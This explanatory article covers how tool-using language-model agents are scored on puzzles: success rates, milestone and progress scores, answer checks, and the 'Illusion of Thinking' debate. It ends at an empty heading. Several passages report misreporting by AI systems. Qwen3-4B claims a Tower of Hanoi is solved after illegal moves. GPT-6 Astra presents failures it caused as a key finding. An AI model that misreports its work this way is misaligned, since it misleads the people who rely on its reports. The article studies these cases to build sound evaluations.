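# Measuring Progress and Final Success of Language-Model Agents on Puzzles with Tools

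## What is a puzzle test for a tool-using agent?

A puzzle test for a language-model agent is an experiment in which researchers give an AI system a puzzle and a set of tools, then record whether it solves the puzzle. The puzzle may be an escape room described in text, a sudoku, a secret code or a maze. Solving it often takes dozens of moves, sometimes hundreds, and most moves reveal only a little. Researchers run these tests to learn how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, complete long tasks on their own, and where they go wrong.

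An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of the situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A language model can only produce text, so it acts through *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format to run a function such as a decoder, a code interpreter or a board checker. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. This software is the test setup, which engineers often call a harness. It also sets the model's instructions, its memory of earlier moves and its limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the harness matters to every score.

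### The five-step room

A small invented puzzle shows the parts. The agent starts in a locked study. An opening message lists a note, a locked drawer, a cipher tool, a machine with two slots and a keypad on the door, and asks for the four-digit code that opens the door. A perfect attempt goes like this:

1. The agent reads the note. It carries the letters VHYHQ IRXU QLQH, a small figure 3 in the corner and the year 1862.
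2. The agent sends the letters to the cipher tool with a shift of 3. The tool moves each letter back three places and returns SEVEN FOUR NINE.
3. The agent enters 749 on the drawer. The drawer opens, and inside lies a brass tag with the number 2051.
4. The agent puts 2051 into slot A of the machine and 1862, from the note, into slot B. The machine returns 3913.
5. The agent submits 3913 at the keypad, and the door opens.

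The *environment* is the program that simulates the room and carries out the agent's actions. It keeps a complete record of the room, called the *hidden state*, which includes the final code, the contents of the drawer, whether the drawer is open, and which number belongs in which slot. The agent never sees the full record, but after each action it receives an *observation*, a message or picture that discloses part of the state, such as that the drawer is now open and has a brass tag in it. *AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for testing agents on games and puzzles, took these terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward.

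A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one puzzle. It ends when the agent solves the puzzle, gives up or exhausts its *budget*, the limit on actions or time. Budgets vary widely. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of board puzzles that agents play through screenshots and mouse actions, allows an hour. MultiNet v2.0, a maze test introduced in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), allows three times as many actions as the shortest solution needs and ends a run after 30 consecutive steps in which nothing changes. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) lets agents continue on sudoku-like puzzles until they solve them or give up. Its median run took 29 turns and its longest took 1,221.

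The goal of the five-step room is binary. The keypad accepts only 3913, so 3914 fails just as 0000 does. The agent's own account doesn't count toward success either. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, and the evaluator ignores the announcement and checks the airline's database for a reservation.

On the way to the goal, the agent gets partial feedback, which narrows down the answer without revealing it. Suppose the agent puts 2051 into slot A and 749 into slot B, and the machine returns an error that the input in slot B is wrong. The agent now knows that 2051, the number on the tag, is in the right slot and that slot B needs a different number, but it still has to work out that this number is the year on the note. Published tests give similar feedback. In Gioacchini and colleagues' version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent that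 guesses 1234 may learn that one digit is correct but in the wrong position. Waugh's board checker returns messages such as "Two shaded cells are adjacent", which identify the broken rule but not how to fix it.

Some mistakes produce no error message. If the agent decodes the note with a shift of 4, the cipher tool runs as requested and returns gibberish. The agent has to recognise the mistake itself.

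### Two audiences for feedback

The agent needs feedback to choose its next move, while the evaluator needs it to grade the run and may read the hidden state to get it. In the five-step room, the evaluator can log which steps the agent has completed after every action. Showing the agent that log would give it a hint. For example, an agent that didn't understand the cipher could try the 25 shifts one by one and stop when the number of completed steps rose.

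Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the board state and all grading signals private to the evaluator. This separation is especially important in two of their six games, where a legal move can lead to a *dead end*, a position from which the puzzle can't be solved. The agent receives no signal when it reaches one and must infer from the board that it should restart. An automatic reset would reveal the dead end, so the researchers left restarting to the agent.

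Waugh instead gave the agent the checker as a tool, which made a large difference for some models. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved none of 30 puzzles when it had to write out the whole solution at once, but 30% of them when it could make moves, check the board and correct itself. The agent also gained many more turns, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A trial by the MultiNet researchers isolates it better. They ran three models on 15 mazes, giving them a picture and a text description of the current state after each action, and the models solved the maze in 27 of 45 runs. When the researchers removed only the text, the number fell to 5. Success rates therefore depend on the feedback as well as the puzzle, so two rates for the same puzzle are hard to compare if the agents received different observations.

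### Why researchers use puzzles

Most of the tests fall into a few families:

- **Escape rooms**, in which the agent inspects objects and uses tools in the right order to find an exit code. The five-step room is a miniature of those that Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEscapeBench*, generate by program.
- **Logic grids** and their pencil-puzzle cousins, in which the agent fills a board under fixed rules, as in sudoku.
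- **Code-breaking**, in which the agent guesses a secret and receives a reply to each guess, as in Mastermind.
- **Puzzle hunts**, in which the solver must work out what each puzzle in a chain is asking for before solving it.
- **Unfamiliar games**, in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing; in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it must discover the goal as well.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists other genres, including riddles and cryptic crosswords, but many tests in these genres require a single written answer and give the model nothing to act on.

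All these puzzles are attractive partly because a program can check the answers. It can compare 3913 with the stored code, for example, so nobody has to judge quality, as they would with an essay or a plan. Waugh also used a constraint solver, a program that searches for every arrangement the rules permit, to confirm that each puzzle has exactly one solution.

Researchers can also adjust a puzzle's length and components. Adding a sixth step to the room would require only another locked box. Guo and colleagues generate rooms with 5 to 25 linked tools and objects. The MultiNet mazes have shortest solutions of 9 to 106 actions, and their designers can add a key and door, or a switch and gate, without changing the display, the available actions or the scoring. This gives researchers a better chance of identifying why an agent fails. Tasks from an office or a software project are harder to compare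 because they usually differ in many ways at once.

The remaining reason is that an invented room with invented tools gives an agent much less to recall from training. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of how to book travel, fix common bugs and manage files, so an agent that succeeds at one of these tasks may have recalled a procedure rather than worked one out.

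This advantage holds only for new puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports tests of 11 language models on riddles and logic puzzles, some in their well-known form and some with a changed condition that made the question trivial. The best models were nearly perfect on the familiar versions but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they repeated the remembered solution to the original puzzle. Test designers respond by generating fresh puzzles or, like Waugh, by choosing ones whose solutions rarely appear online. Even then, an agent may follow habits from older puzzles. In a MultiNet maze, the agent must stand on a key to pick it up, whereas in MiniGrid, the older maze software on which the test builds, it picks up a key from the neighbouring cell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried the MiniGrid way 570 times and the correct way 7 times.

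Puzzles leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. A puzzle contains everything the agent needs, has one right answer, and defines in advance what counts as finished. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models recurring tasks from their own research institute, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standard for human staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Nothing in that task alerted it to the mistake, as the machine in a puzzle does when it reports a wrong input in slot B. Newer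 models still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

GPT-6 Astra also completed 91.7% of the objectives in LongPuzzleBench, where an objective is usually a series of levels that the agent must solve in full. That figure and the 65% measure different things, so the size of the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, the puzzle result does not reliably predict performance on office work, or even on other puzzles, since the same model solved 11 of 50 MultiNet mazes.

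### Success rate and progress

The *success rate* is the share of runs that fully solve the puzzle. A *milestone* is an intermediate state or result that the evaluator marked as a step towards the solution, such as the open drawer. A *progress score* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the puzzle a run completed.

Two agents might each attempt the five-step room ten times. The first always reads the note but never decodes it, and the second always opens the drawer but then fails at the machine. Both have a success rate of zero. If the five steps are equally weighted milestones, the progress scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and a developer can see that the agents need different fixes.

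Gioacchini and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They granted that success rates track the technology's overall progress, but found them of little use to someone trying to improve an agent. A developer wants to know whether the agent fails completely or solves part of the task, whether it always fails at the same step, and whether more time would help. Ma, Zhang and colleagues similarly complained in *AgentBoard* that success rates barely distinguished the open-source models of the time.

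Models have improved a great deal since, but the difficulty persists wherever the puzzles are hard enough for the agents under test. In LongPuzzleBench, four models specialised in operating screens completed no objectives, and their progress scores ranged from 0.025 to 0.066. Those scores separate the four models, but mostly they show that all of them remained close to the start. In the main MultiNet test, three models solved 6 mazes in 150 runs. That was too few for a statistical analysis of what makes a maze hard, so the researchers analysed progress instead, measured by how much each run shortened the remaining route to the goal.

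The two measures ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most mazes, 4 of its 50, but had the lowest average progress score, 0.14. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B each solved one maze and averaged 0.18. Neither gap is large, and the researchers concluded that the test could show where these models failed but could not rank them.

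## What does a correct final answer show?

A success rate is calculated from a yes-or-no verdict on each run. A yes means that the agent submitted something the evaluator's check accepts, but it doesn't show that the agent worked through the puzzle. In the five-step room, the door opens for any agent that enters 3913, whether it used the machine, added the two numbers itself or guessed. The verdict also depends on the kind of check, and each kind is prone to different errors.

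### How evaluators check an answer

*Exact match* compares the submitted text with a stored answer. It suits the keypad, because there is only one way to enter 3913, but it often rejects correct answers written in words. *Puzzling-Bench* tries to reduce these rejections by converting number words to digits, removing phrases such as "the answer is" and ignoring punctuation before it compares. Even so, exact match accepted only 45–60% of the answers that the full scoring procedure accepted. It also rejects valid answers that differ from the stored one, and one of the researchers estimates that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. Exact match can also accept answers that were guessed, remembered or reached through two errors that cancel out.

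A *terminal-state check* ignores wording and inspects the puzzle when the run ends, for example to see whether the door is open. The danger is that the agent broke the rules to reach the goal or only claims to have reached it. Both can happen in Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model wrote 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. After another 40 steps of invalid moves, it wrote that every disk was on the target peg, so an evaluator who relied on that claim would pass the run.

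The remedy is to check the final state in an environment that blocks illegal moves. This check will still accept a solution the agent reached by blind trial and error, and reject a run that solved the puzzle and then undid the last step. If the designer stored only one finished board as the answer, the check will also reject every other valid solution.

A *rule checker* is a program that accepts any solution that obeys the puzzle's rules, so it avoids that last error. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used one to replay each model's list of moves. For every Hanoi move, their program checks that the pegs exist, there is a disk to move, the named disk is on top, and it won't land on a smaller one.

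A rule checker can give the wrong verdict when it tests for something other than what the task asks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, noticed this in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle from the same study. The prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any legal sequence, so a model could pass with a longer one. If a puzzle has no solution, a rule checker fails every reply, including one that correctly explains why it can't be solved. When a puzzle has exactly one solution, as in Waugh's Pencil Puzzle Bench, a rule checker gives the same verdict as an exact match on the finished board.

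### The odds of a lucky guess

None of these checks detects a guess, so the evaluator has to make guesses unlikely to succeed. Suppose a puzzle has N equally likely candidate answers, the agent may submit k different ones, and the environment replies only "right" or "wrong". The first guess misses with probability (N − 1)/N. If it misses, N − 1 candidates remain, and the second guess misses with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1). When we multiply k such terms, nearly everything cancels and leaves (N − k)/N. The chance of passing is therefore

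P(pass) = k/N.

A four-digit keypad has 10,000 possible codes, so one guess succeeds 0.01% of the time and 100 different guesses succeed 1% of the time. In general, k different guesses among N candidates succeed with probability k/N. If an agent doesn't keep track of its guesses and may repeat them, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ. The two probabilities are nearly equal when k is small relative to N. With 10,000 guesses, an agent that may repeat guesses succeeds about 63% of the time, while one that never repeats them always succeeds.

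The N in the formula is the number of candidates that remain plausible to the agent, which can be far smaller than the number the keypad allows. For example, an agent might have opened the drawer and have the numbers 749, 1862 and 2051, but not have touched the machine. If it supposes that the code is the sum or difference of two of them, it gets six results, of which five have four digits: 3913, 2800, 2611, 1302 and 1113. If the keypad allows three attempts and the agent has no reason to prefer one candidate, it gets out 60% of the time. An evaluator who calculated with all 10,000 codes would expect 0.03%.

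Candidates are rarely equally likely. An agent that tries the likeliest first passes with a probability equal to the sum of the k largest probabilities. In a puzzle hunt, the largest can be very large because the answer is usually a word or phrase that fits a theme. In an invented puzzle from a hunt about chess, the first letters of six clue answers spell the final answer. The agent solves four clues and has C ? S T L ?. Very few of the 676 possible letter combinations for the two gaps make an English word. CASTLE and COSTLY both do, but only CASTLE fits the theme. The agent submits CASTLE with two clues unsolved and gets full credit under exact match.

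A metapuzzle combines the answers to earlier puzzles in a hunt. Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* page describes 77 metapuzzles that the designers kept because a solver could work them out from the titles and the earlier answers. That is a legitimate way to solve a metapuzzle, but a correct answer doesn't show that the solver could have solved the earlier puzzles.

### EnigmaEval and its single number

EnigmaEval is the best-known test of language models on puzzle hunts. Wang, Lee and colleagues, from Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIT, collected 1,184 puzzles for it that typically take teams of skilled solvers hours to days. The model must write out its steps and then a final answer, but the evaluators check only whether the final answer exactly matches the stored solution.

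Of the puzzles, 949 are classed as normal and come mostly from events for beginners. The other 235 are classed as hard. They come from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt and need five or more complex steps, with little confirmation along the way. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved about 7% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones.

Scores have risen substantially since then. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* page with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.8%. The margins of error are almost three points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 came next, with 25.4% and 23.5%.

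The combined score makes it hard to tell which kind of puzzle the newer models have learned to solve. A model could reach 39.3% by solving 49% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI, which republishes the results, still described scores on the hard group as near zero. Epoch also notes that Scale tested most of the models after the benchmark's release and marks their results with contamination warnings, meaning that a model may have seen the test material in training. The original puzzles came from online archives, so models may have remembered some correct answers instead of working them out.

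A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have misread a grid in the original document and reasoned well from there. *EnigmaEval* therefore also tests models on transcriptions that people prepared by hand. *PuzzleWorld*, a puzzle-hunt benchmark, grades individual steps. The best model it tested solved 18% of the puzzles but reached 40% accuracy on the steps.

### Reference answers, judges and missing runs

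When answers are free text, evaluators often add a judge model, a language model that decides whether a submitted answer means the same as the stored one. *Puzzling-Bench*, from November 2026, measured how much this choice matters. The researchers tested nine models, without tools, on 255 written puzzles. When an answer failed the exact-match check, they gave a judge the puzzle, a short reference answer and the full answer that the puzzle's author had accepted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange.

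The judge decided roughly half of each score, but the choice among strong judges made little difference. Three judges, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, agreed on 95–97% of verdicts, and changing the judge moved no model's score by more than 1.6 points. No judge noticeably favoured models from its own company. In a separate comparison, weaker judges differed more from the main judge. Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

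The reference answer mattered at least as much as the choice among strong judges. At first the researchers used the first hidden "spoiler" block of each accepted answer as the reference. When an answer had several blocks, the first was a reasoning step about 10% of the time. For one puzzle it read "B and A in a Bacon cipher", while the solution, TRON, appeared three blocks later. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the complete final answer, and scores moved by up to 2.8 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling from 68.9% to 66.1%. The fragments had let the judge accept one part of a multi-part answer as the whole. The scoring errors would probably have been greater if the judge hadn't also seen the full accepted answer.

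A third problem is that some runs never produce an answer. Each call had a limit of 600 seconds, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 each exceeded on 20 puzzles. The researchers calculated accuracy over the completed runs only. When they reran missing puzzles and recovered some answers, Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so excluding these runs removes mostly failures and inflates the accuracy of slow models.

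The treatment of missing results can change a ranking. In the main results, which use the better reference answers, Kimi K3 scores 60.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.0%. But GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 255 puzzles, whereas Kimi K3 has no result for 26, mostly because of timeouts. Counting those 26 as failures would lower Kimi K3's score to about 54.5%. This is the natural way to count for an agent with a fixed budget, since a run that exhausts the budget hasn't solved the puzzle.

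### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a widely reported argument about what failed answers show. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. Most of the argument was about two of these puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their theatrical agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

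The models had to write the complete list of moves in a single reply, without tools. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size each one's accuracy fell to almost zero. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

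Lawsen's reply, most of which Claude Opus wrote, raised two objections to the scoring. First, the Apple team had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every reply to them as a failure. Second, some correct answers would have exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). At about 10 tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so no model could have written out the moves for 13 disks, however well it reasoned.

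The first objection was decisive for the puzzles it covered. The second explains less, because the models failed at around eight disks, far below the limit. Lawsen, who had overestimated the token count in an earlier version, acknowledged this but argued that models choose to cut long lists short, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This was a different test, because a model can pass it by recalling a well-known recursive program, without carrying out any of the 32,767 moves.

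In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. Their best evidence against the output-limit explanation is that, with eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, in which the boat either holds at least four people or holds a smaller number k and has to carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across. The model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. For Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each reply short, and started each prompt from the position the model had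 reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so the output limit can't explain the whole collapse.

That leaves open whether the models misunderstood the puzzle or made slips in carrying out the solution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) favours slips. In its experiment, models had to give the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

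*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) changed the test more radically by giving the models tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some trials it answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. With six pairs and the same boat, the puzzle really is impossible, but a checker that looks only for a valid list of moves would mark that answer wrong. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. When its first plan failed in its own simulation, it found another. The older GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a flawed plan and submitted an invalid solution.

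Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) compared tools more systematically in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, with five trials per puzzle size. Without tools, all four of their models failed every Hanoi trial with nine or more disks. When the models wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it, all four succeeded in every trial up to 13 disks. One correct program solves every size, so adding disks no longer made the models fail. But in Checker Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of checkers, no model solved a single trial with or without Python.

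One result from Song and colleagues can't be right as described. They report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using Python, solved River Crossing in four of five trials at every size up to 13 pairs, and they say they kept Apple's boat sizes. But the puzzles with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs have no solution with a boat that holds three, which is the size Apple used for them. Either the boat was larger than the description implies or the check accepted illegal crossings.

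Newer models than those in the original dispute show the same contrast between the two kinds of test. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, again reports a sharp collapse on long Hanoi puzzles. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models answered 1% of deep multi-step problems correctly without tools and 88% when they could write and run code. Apple's team had excluded tools on purpose, much as a teacher bans software from an exam on integration by hand. Their results are evidence about exact execution without help. A tool-using agent that solves the same puzzle shows instead that it can choose a method, hand over the execution and notice when the result is wrong.

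### One success or repeated success

A correct answer is also weak evidence that the agent would solve the same puzzle again. *Puzzling-Bench* ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and 9 to 13 went from wrong to right.

Two measures describe this variation. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs solves the puzzle, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

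pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate these values for each puzzle and average them. Two agents can have the same success rate of 50% but different pass@3 and pass^3. If one agent has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle in any run, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% and its pass^3 is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If another always solves the same half of the puzzles and never solves the rest, both of its values are 50%.

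In practice p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n recorded runs, c of which succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success, or 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

Pass@k is the relevant measure when a reliable check, such as the keypad, can pick out the one good attempt. Shojaee and colleagues used it as an upper bound on what a model could do with repeated attempts, and it stayed at zero on their largest puzzles. Pass^k matters more when people will depend on every run. Guessing can produce a high pass@k and a very low pass^k. If ten runs each enter one of the five plausible codes at random, at least one opens the door 89% of the time, but all ten do so about once in ten million.

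## How is partial progress turned into a number?

The simplest progress score is the share of milestones a run reached. An agent that gets no further than the drawer in the five-step room, for example, scores 0.6. The score doesn't show how its designers chose which states count as milestones, how much each one counts, and what happens to the credit when an agent undoes earlier progress.

The same failed run can score differently depending on these choices. Suppose the room also has a reset button. The agent reads the note, decodes it, opens the drawer and gets 3913 from the machine. It then presses the reset button instead of going to the keypad. The drawer locks with the tag inside and the machine goes blank, but the note stays unfolded and the decoded text stays on the cipher tool's screen. The agent runs out of moves with two milestones in place, down from a peak of four.

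### Best-so-far and end-state credit

*Best-so-far credit* scores a run by the highest progress it reached at any time, even if the agent later lost that progress. *End-state credit* counts only the milestones that still hold when the run ends. If pₜ is the share of milestones in place after action t, and the run ends after action T, then

best-so-far credit = max(p₀, p₁, …, p_T) and end-state credit = p_T.

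The run with the reset gets 0.8 in best-so-far credit and 0.4 in end-state credit. Its success score is 0 either way.

The lower figure can understate the agent's progress. The agent has already seen the number 3913 and could open the door with one more move, but end-state credit depends only on the state of the room, not on what the agent has learned. Best-so-far credit fits a case like this, though it can overstate the progress of a run that has ended up in a dead end.

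Ma and colleagues score an agent by its best progress so far in AgentBoard, which they describe as the first benchmark with a fine-grained progress measure. Gioacchini and colleagues use a score that can also fall. In their version of Mastermind, progress is the share of digits in the right position in the current guess. If the code is 5618, the guess 2318 scores 0.5, and a follow-up guess of 2381 scores 0, even if the agent made it to test an idea. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported score is for the last guess or the best one.

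### Matching the goal or counting subgoals

AgentBoard covers nine kinds of task, from text adventures to online shopping, and Ma and colleagues needed two formulas for them. In some tasks a program can measure how closely the current state resembles the goal. In a spreadsheet task, for example, it compares the agent's table with the correct one cell by cell. If f(s, g) is the resemblance between state s and goal g, from 0 to 1, then progress after action t is

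rₜ = the maximum of f(sᵢ, g) over all i from 0 to t.

In other tasks, half-finished states are hard to compare with the goal, so a person divides the goal into K subgoals, g₁ to g_K. Progress is then

rₜ = the maximum of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ) over all i from 0 to t,

where f is 1 if the state fits the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the score from 0 to 0.25.

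The resemblance formula is based on the assumptions that a state that looks like the goal is close to it and that a low score means little progress. In practice, even a weak model can score high on some tasks. In the shopping task, a product that meets some of the customer's requirements gets partial credit. Llama2-13b, a small model from 2023, averaged 63.5% progress there but bought the right product only 10.8% of the time. In the text adventures, which use subgoals, the same model averaged 3.2%. GPT-4 was only 13 points ahead of it in shopping but 49 points ahead in the adventures. The overall AgentBoard score averages all nine tasks, so it combines scales on which the same number stands for very different amounts of work.

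The subgoal formula assumes that every solution passes through the same subgoals. To make this true, Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems until each had a single sequence of subgoals. In the science tasks, they told the agent which tools and rooms to use. Agents could still take detours between subgoals, but they had to reach every subgoal to finish.

Results from Gioacchini and colleagues suggest that without this precaution, a solved game can score less than 1. Their GPT-4 agent solved 86% of its games in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, but its average progress was only 74%. If every solved game had scored 1, average progress would have been at least 86%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the milestones were a fixed sequence of actions and the agent sometimes found another way to the object.

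A list of subgoals can also leave out the action that ends the task. In AgentBoard's database-query tasks, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60% against 52.5%) but succeeded about half as often (13.3% against 25%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action in tool tasks.

They also checked whether the scores agree with human judgment. They collected 60 runs for each of eight tasks, and four of the researchers rated every run as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% complete without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between the average rating and the automatic score exceeded 0.95 on every task.

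The correlation between the human ratings and the automatic score is good evidence that the score isn't arbitrary, but it's weaker than it looks. The raters belonged to the team that designed the measure, so they probably shared the team's idea of what a step is. The runs came from three models, one of which, GPT-4, was far stronger than the others. When a sample ranges from complete successes to runs that barely started, the correlation will be high even if the ratings in between are rough. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would have been a perfect 1 even if the raters had given every run exactly half its automatic score.

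### A bonus for finishing

Under a plain share of milestones, the step that solves the puzzle is worth no more than any other. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, wanted to reward completion more strongly. They built a simulated software firm with 175 office tasks, divided each task into checkpoints worth a set number of points, and scored each run as

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

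where F is 1 if the run passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

One worked example is a project-management task worth 8 points. The agent moves unfinished issues to the next work period (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It downloads the code but fails to run a test on it (1 of 2). It never writes the report (0 of 2) or revises it after feedback (0 of 1). The agent earns 4 of the 8 points, and this fraction is halved to give a score of 0.25.

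With equal points for the five steps, the run with the reset scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the evaluator counts the points at its best moment, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the evaluator counts them at the end. The run's end-state credit before it is multiplied by 0.5 also happens to be 0.4, so readers can't tell from a score of 0.4 alone which rule produced it.

The formula gives finishing as much weight as all the work before it, so a failed run scores below 0.5 and a complete one scores 1. An average over many runs combines the success rate with the average share of points earned. Doubling the average score and subtracting the success rate recovers that share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so it earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points on average. Its completed tasks account for 30.3 of those percentage points. The other 18 come from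 the 69.7% of tasks it failed, on which it earned about 26% of the available points.

Even with this bonus, an agent that solves some puzzles can rank below one that solves none. *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 20 virtual escape rooms with an average of 8.4 checkpoints each. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 18.5% of the checkpoints but never escaped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 11.1% but escaped in about one run out of 15. Applying the half-for-completion formula to these averages gives Claude just under 9% and Gemini 9.3%. A developer who cares mainly about escapes would need a larger bonus or, better, the escape rate itself.

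### Steps that depend on other steps

Adding up milestones separately can reward an agent for a late step that it reached by luck. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, use a rule that withholds this credit. Their test has 300 tasks in 20 web applications, such as a file store and a flight search. For each task, people write a short list of criteria and record which criteria depend on others. With n criteria, the score is

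S = (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if the run meets criterion i and all its prerequisites, and 0 otherwise. In the five-step room, an agent that opened the drawer by trying codes at random would get no credit for the drawer if that step depended on decoding the note. The run with the reset loses nothing under this rule, because the two milestones it keeps are the first two in the chain.

The rule assumes that every prerequisite is necessary. Suppose the second criterion requires the agent to send the letters to the cipher tool. An agent might read the note, work out the cipher without the tool, open the drawer and get 3913 from the machine, but never enter it. It meets three of the five criteria, so a plain count gives it 0.6. If each step depends on the one before, the drawer and the machine don't count either, because the tool call is missing, and the score drops to 0.2. Even if the agent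 opened the door, the task would still count as a failure, because success requires the run to meet every criterion.

Kerboua and colleagues reduce this risk by using more than one grader for many criteria. A program first checks the application's data or the agent's answer. If the criterion is unmet, a second program looks for expected patterns in the agent's actions, and a judge model then reads the whole run, so a correct but unexpected solution can still pass. When the expected result is unambiguous, only the first program is used.

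In their results, Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, completed 62.3% of the tasks, and Kimi 3.1 Pro, running in a different test setup, OpenCode, completed 60.7%. But Kimi's average partial score was 73.8%, and Claude's was 73.5%. Since every completed task scores 1, Kimi must have made up the difference on its failed runs, where it earned about 33% of the credit and Claude earned about 30%. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two agents. Across all five coding agents in the test, 59% of the failed runs earned some credit.

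### Strict and loose scores for the same run

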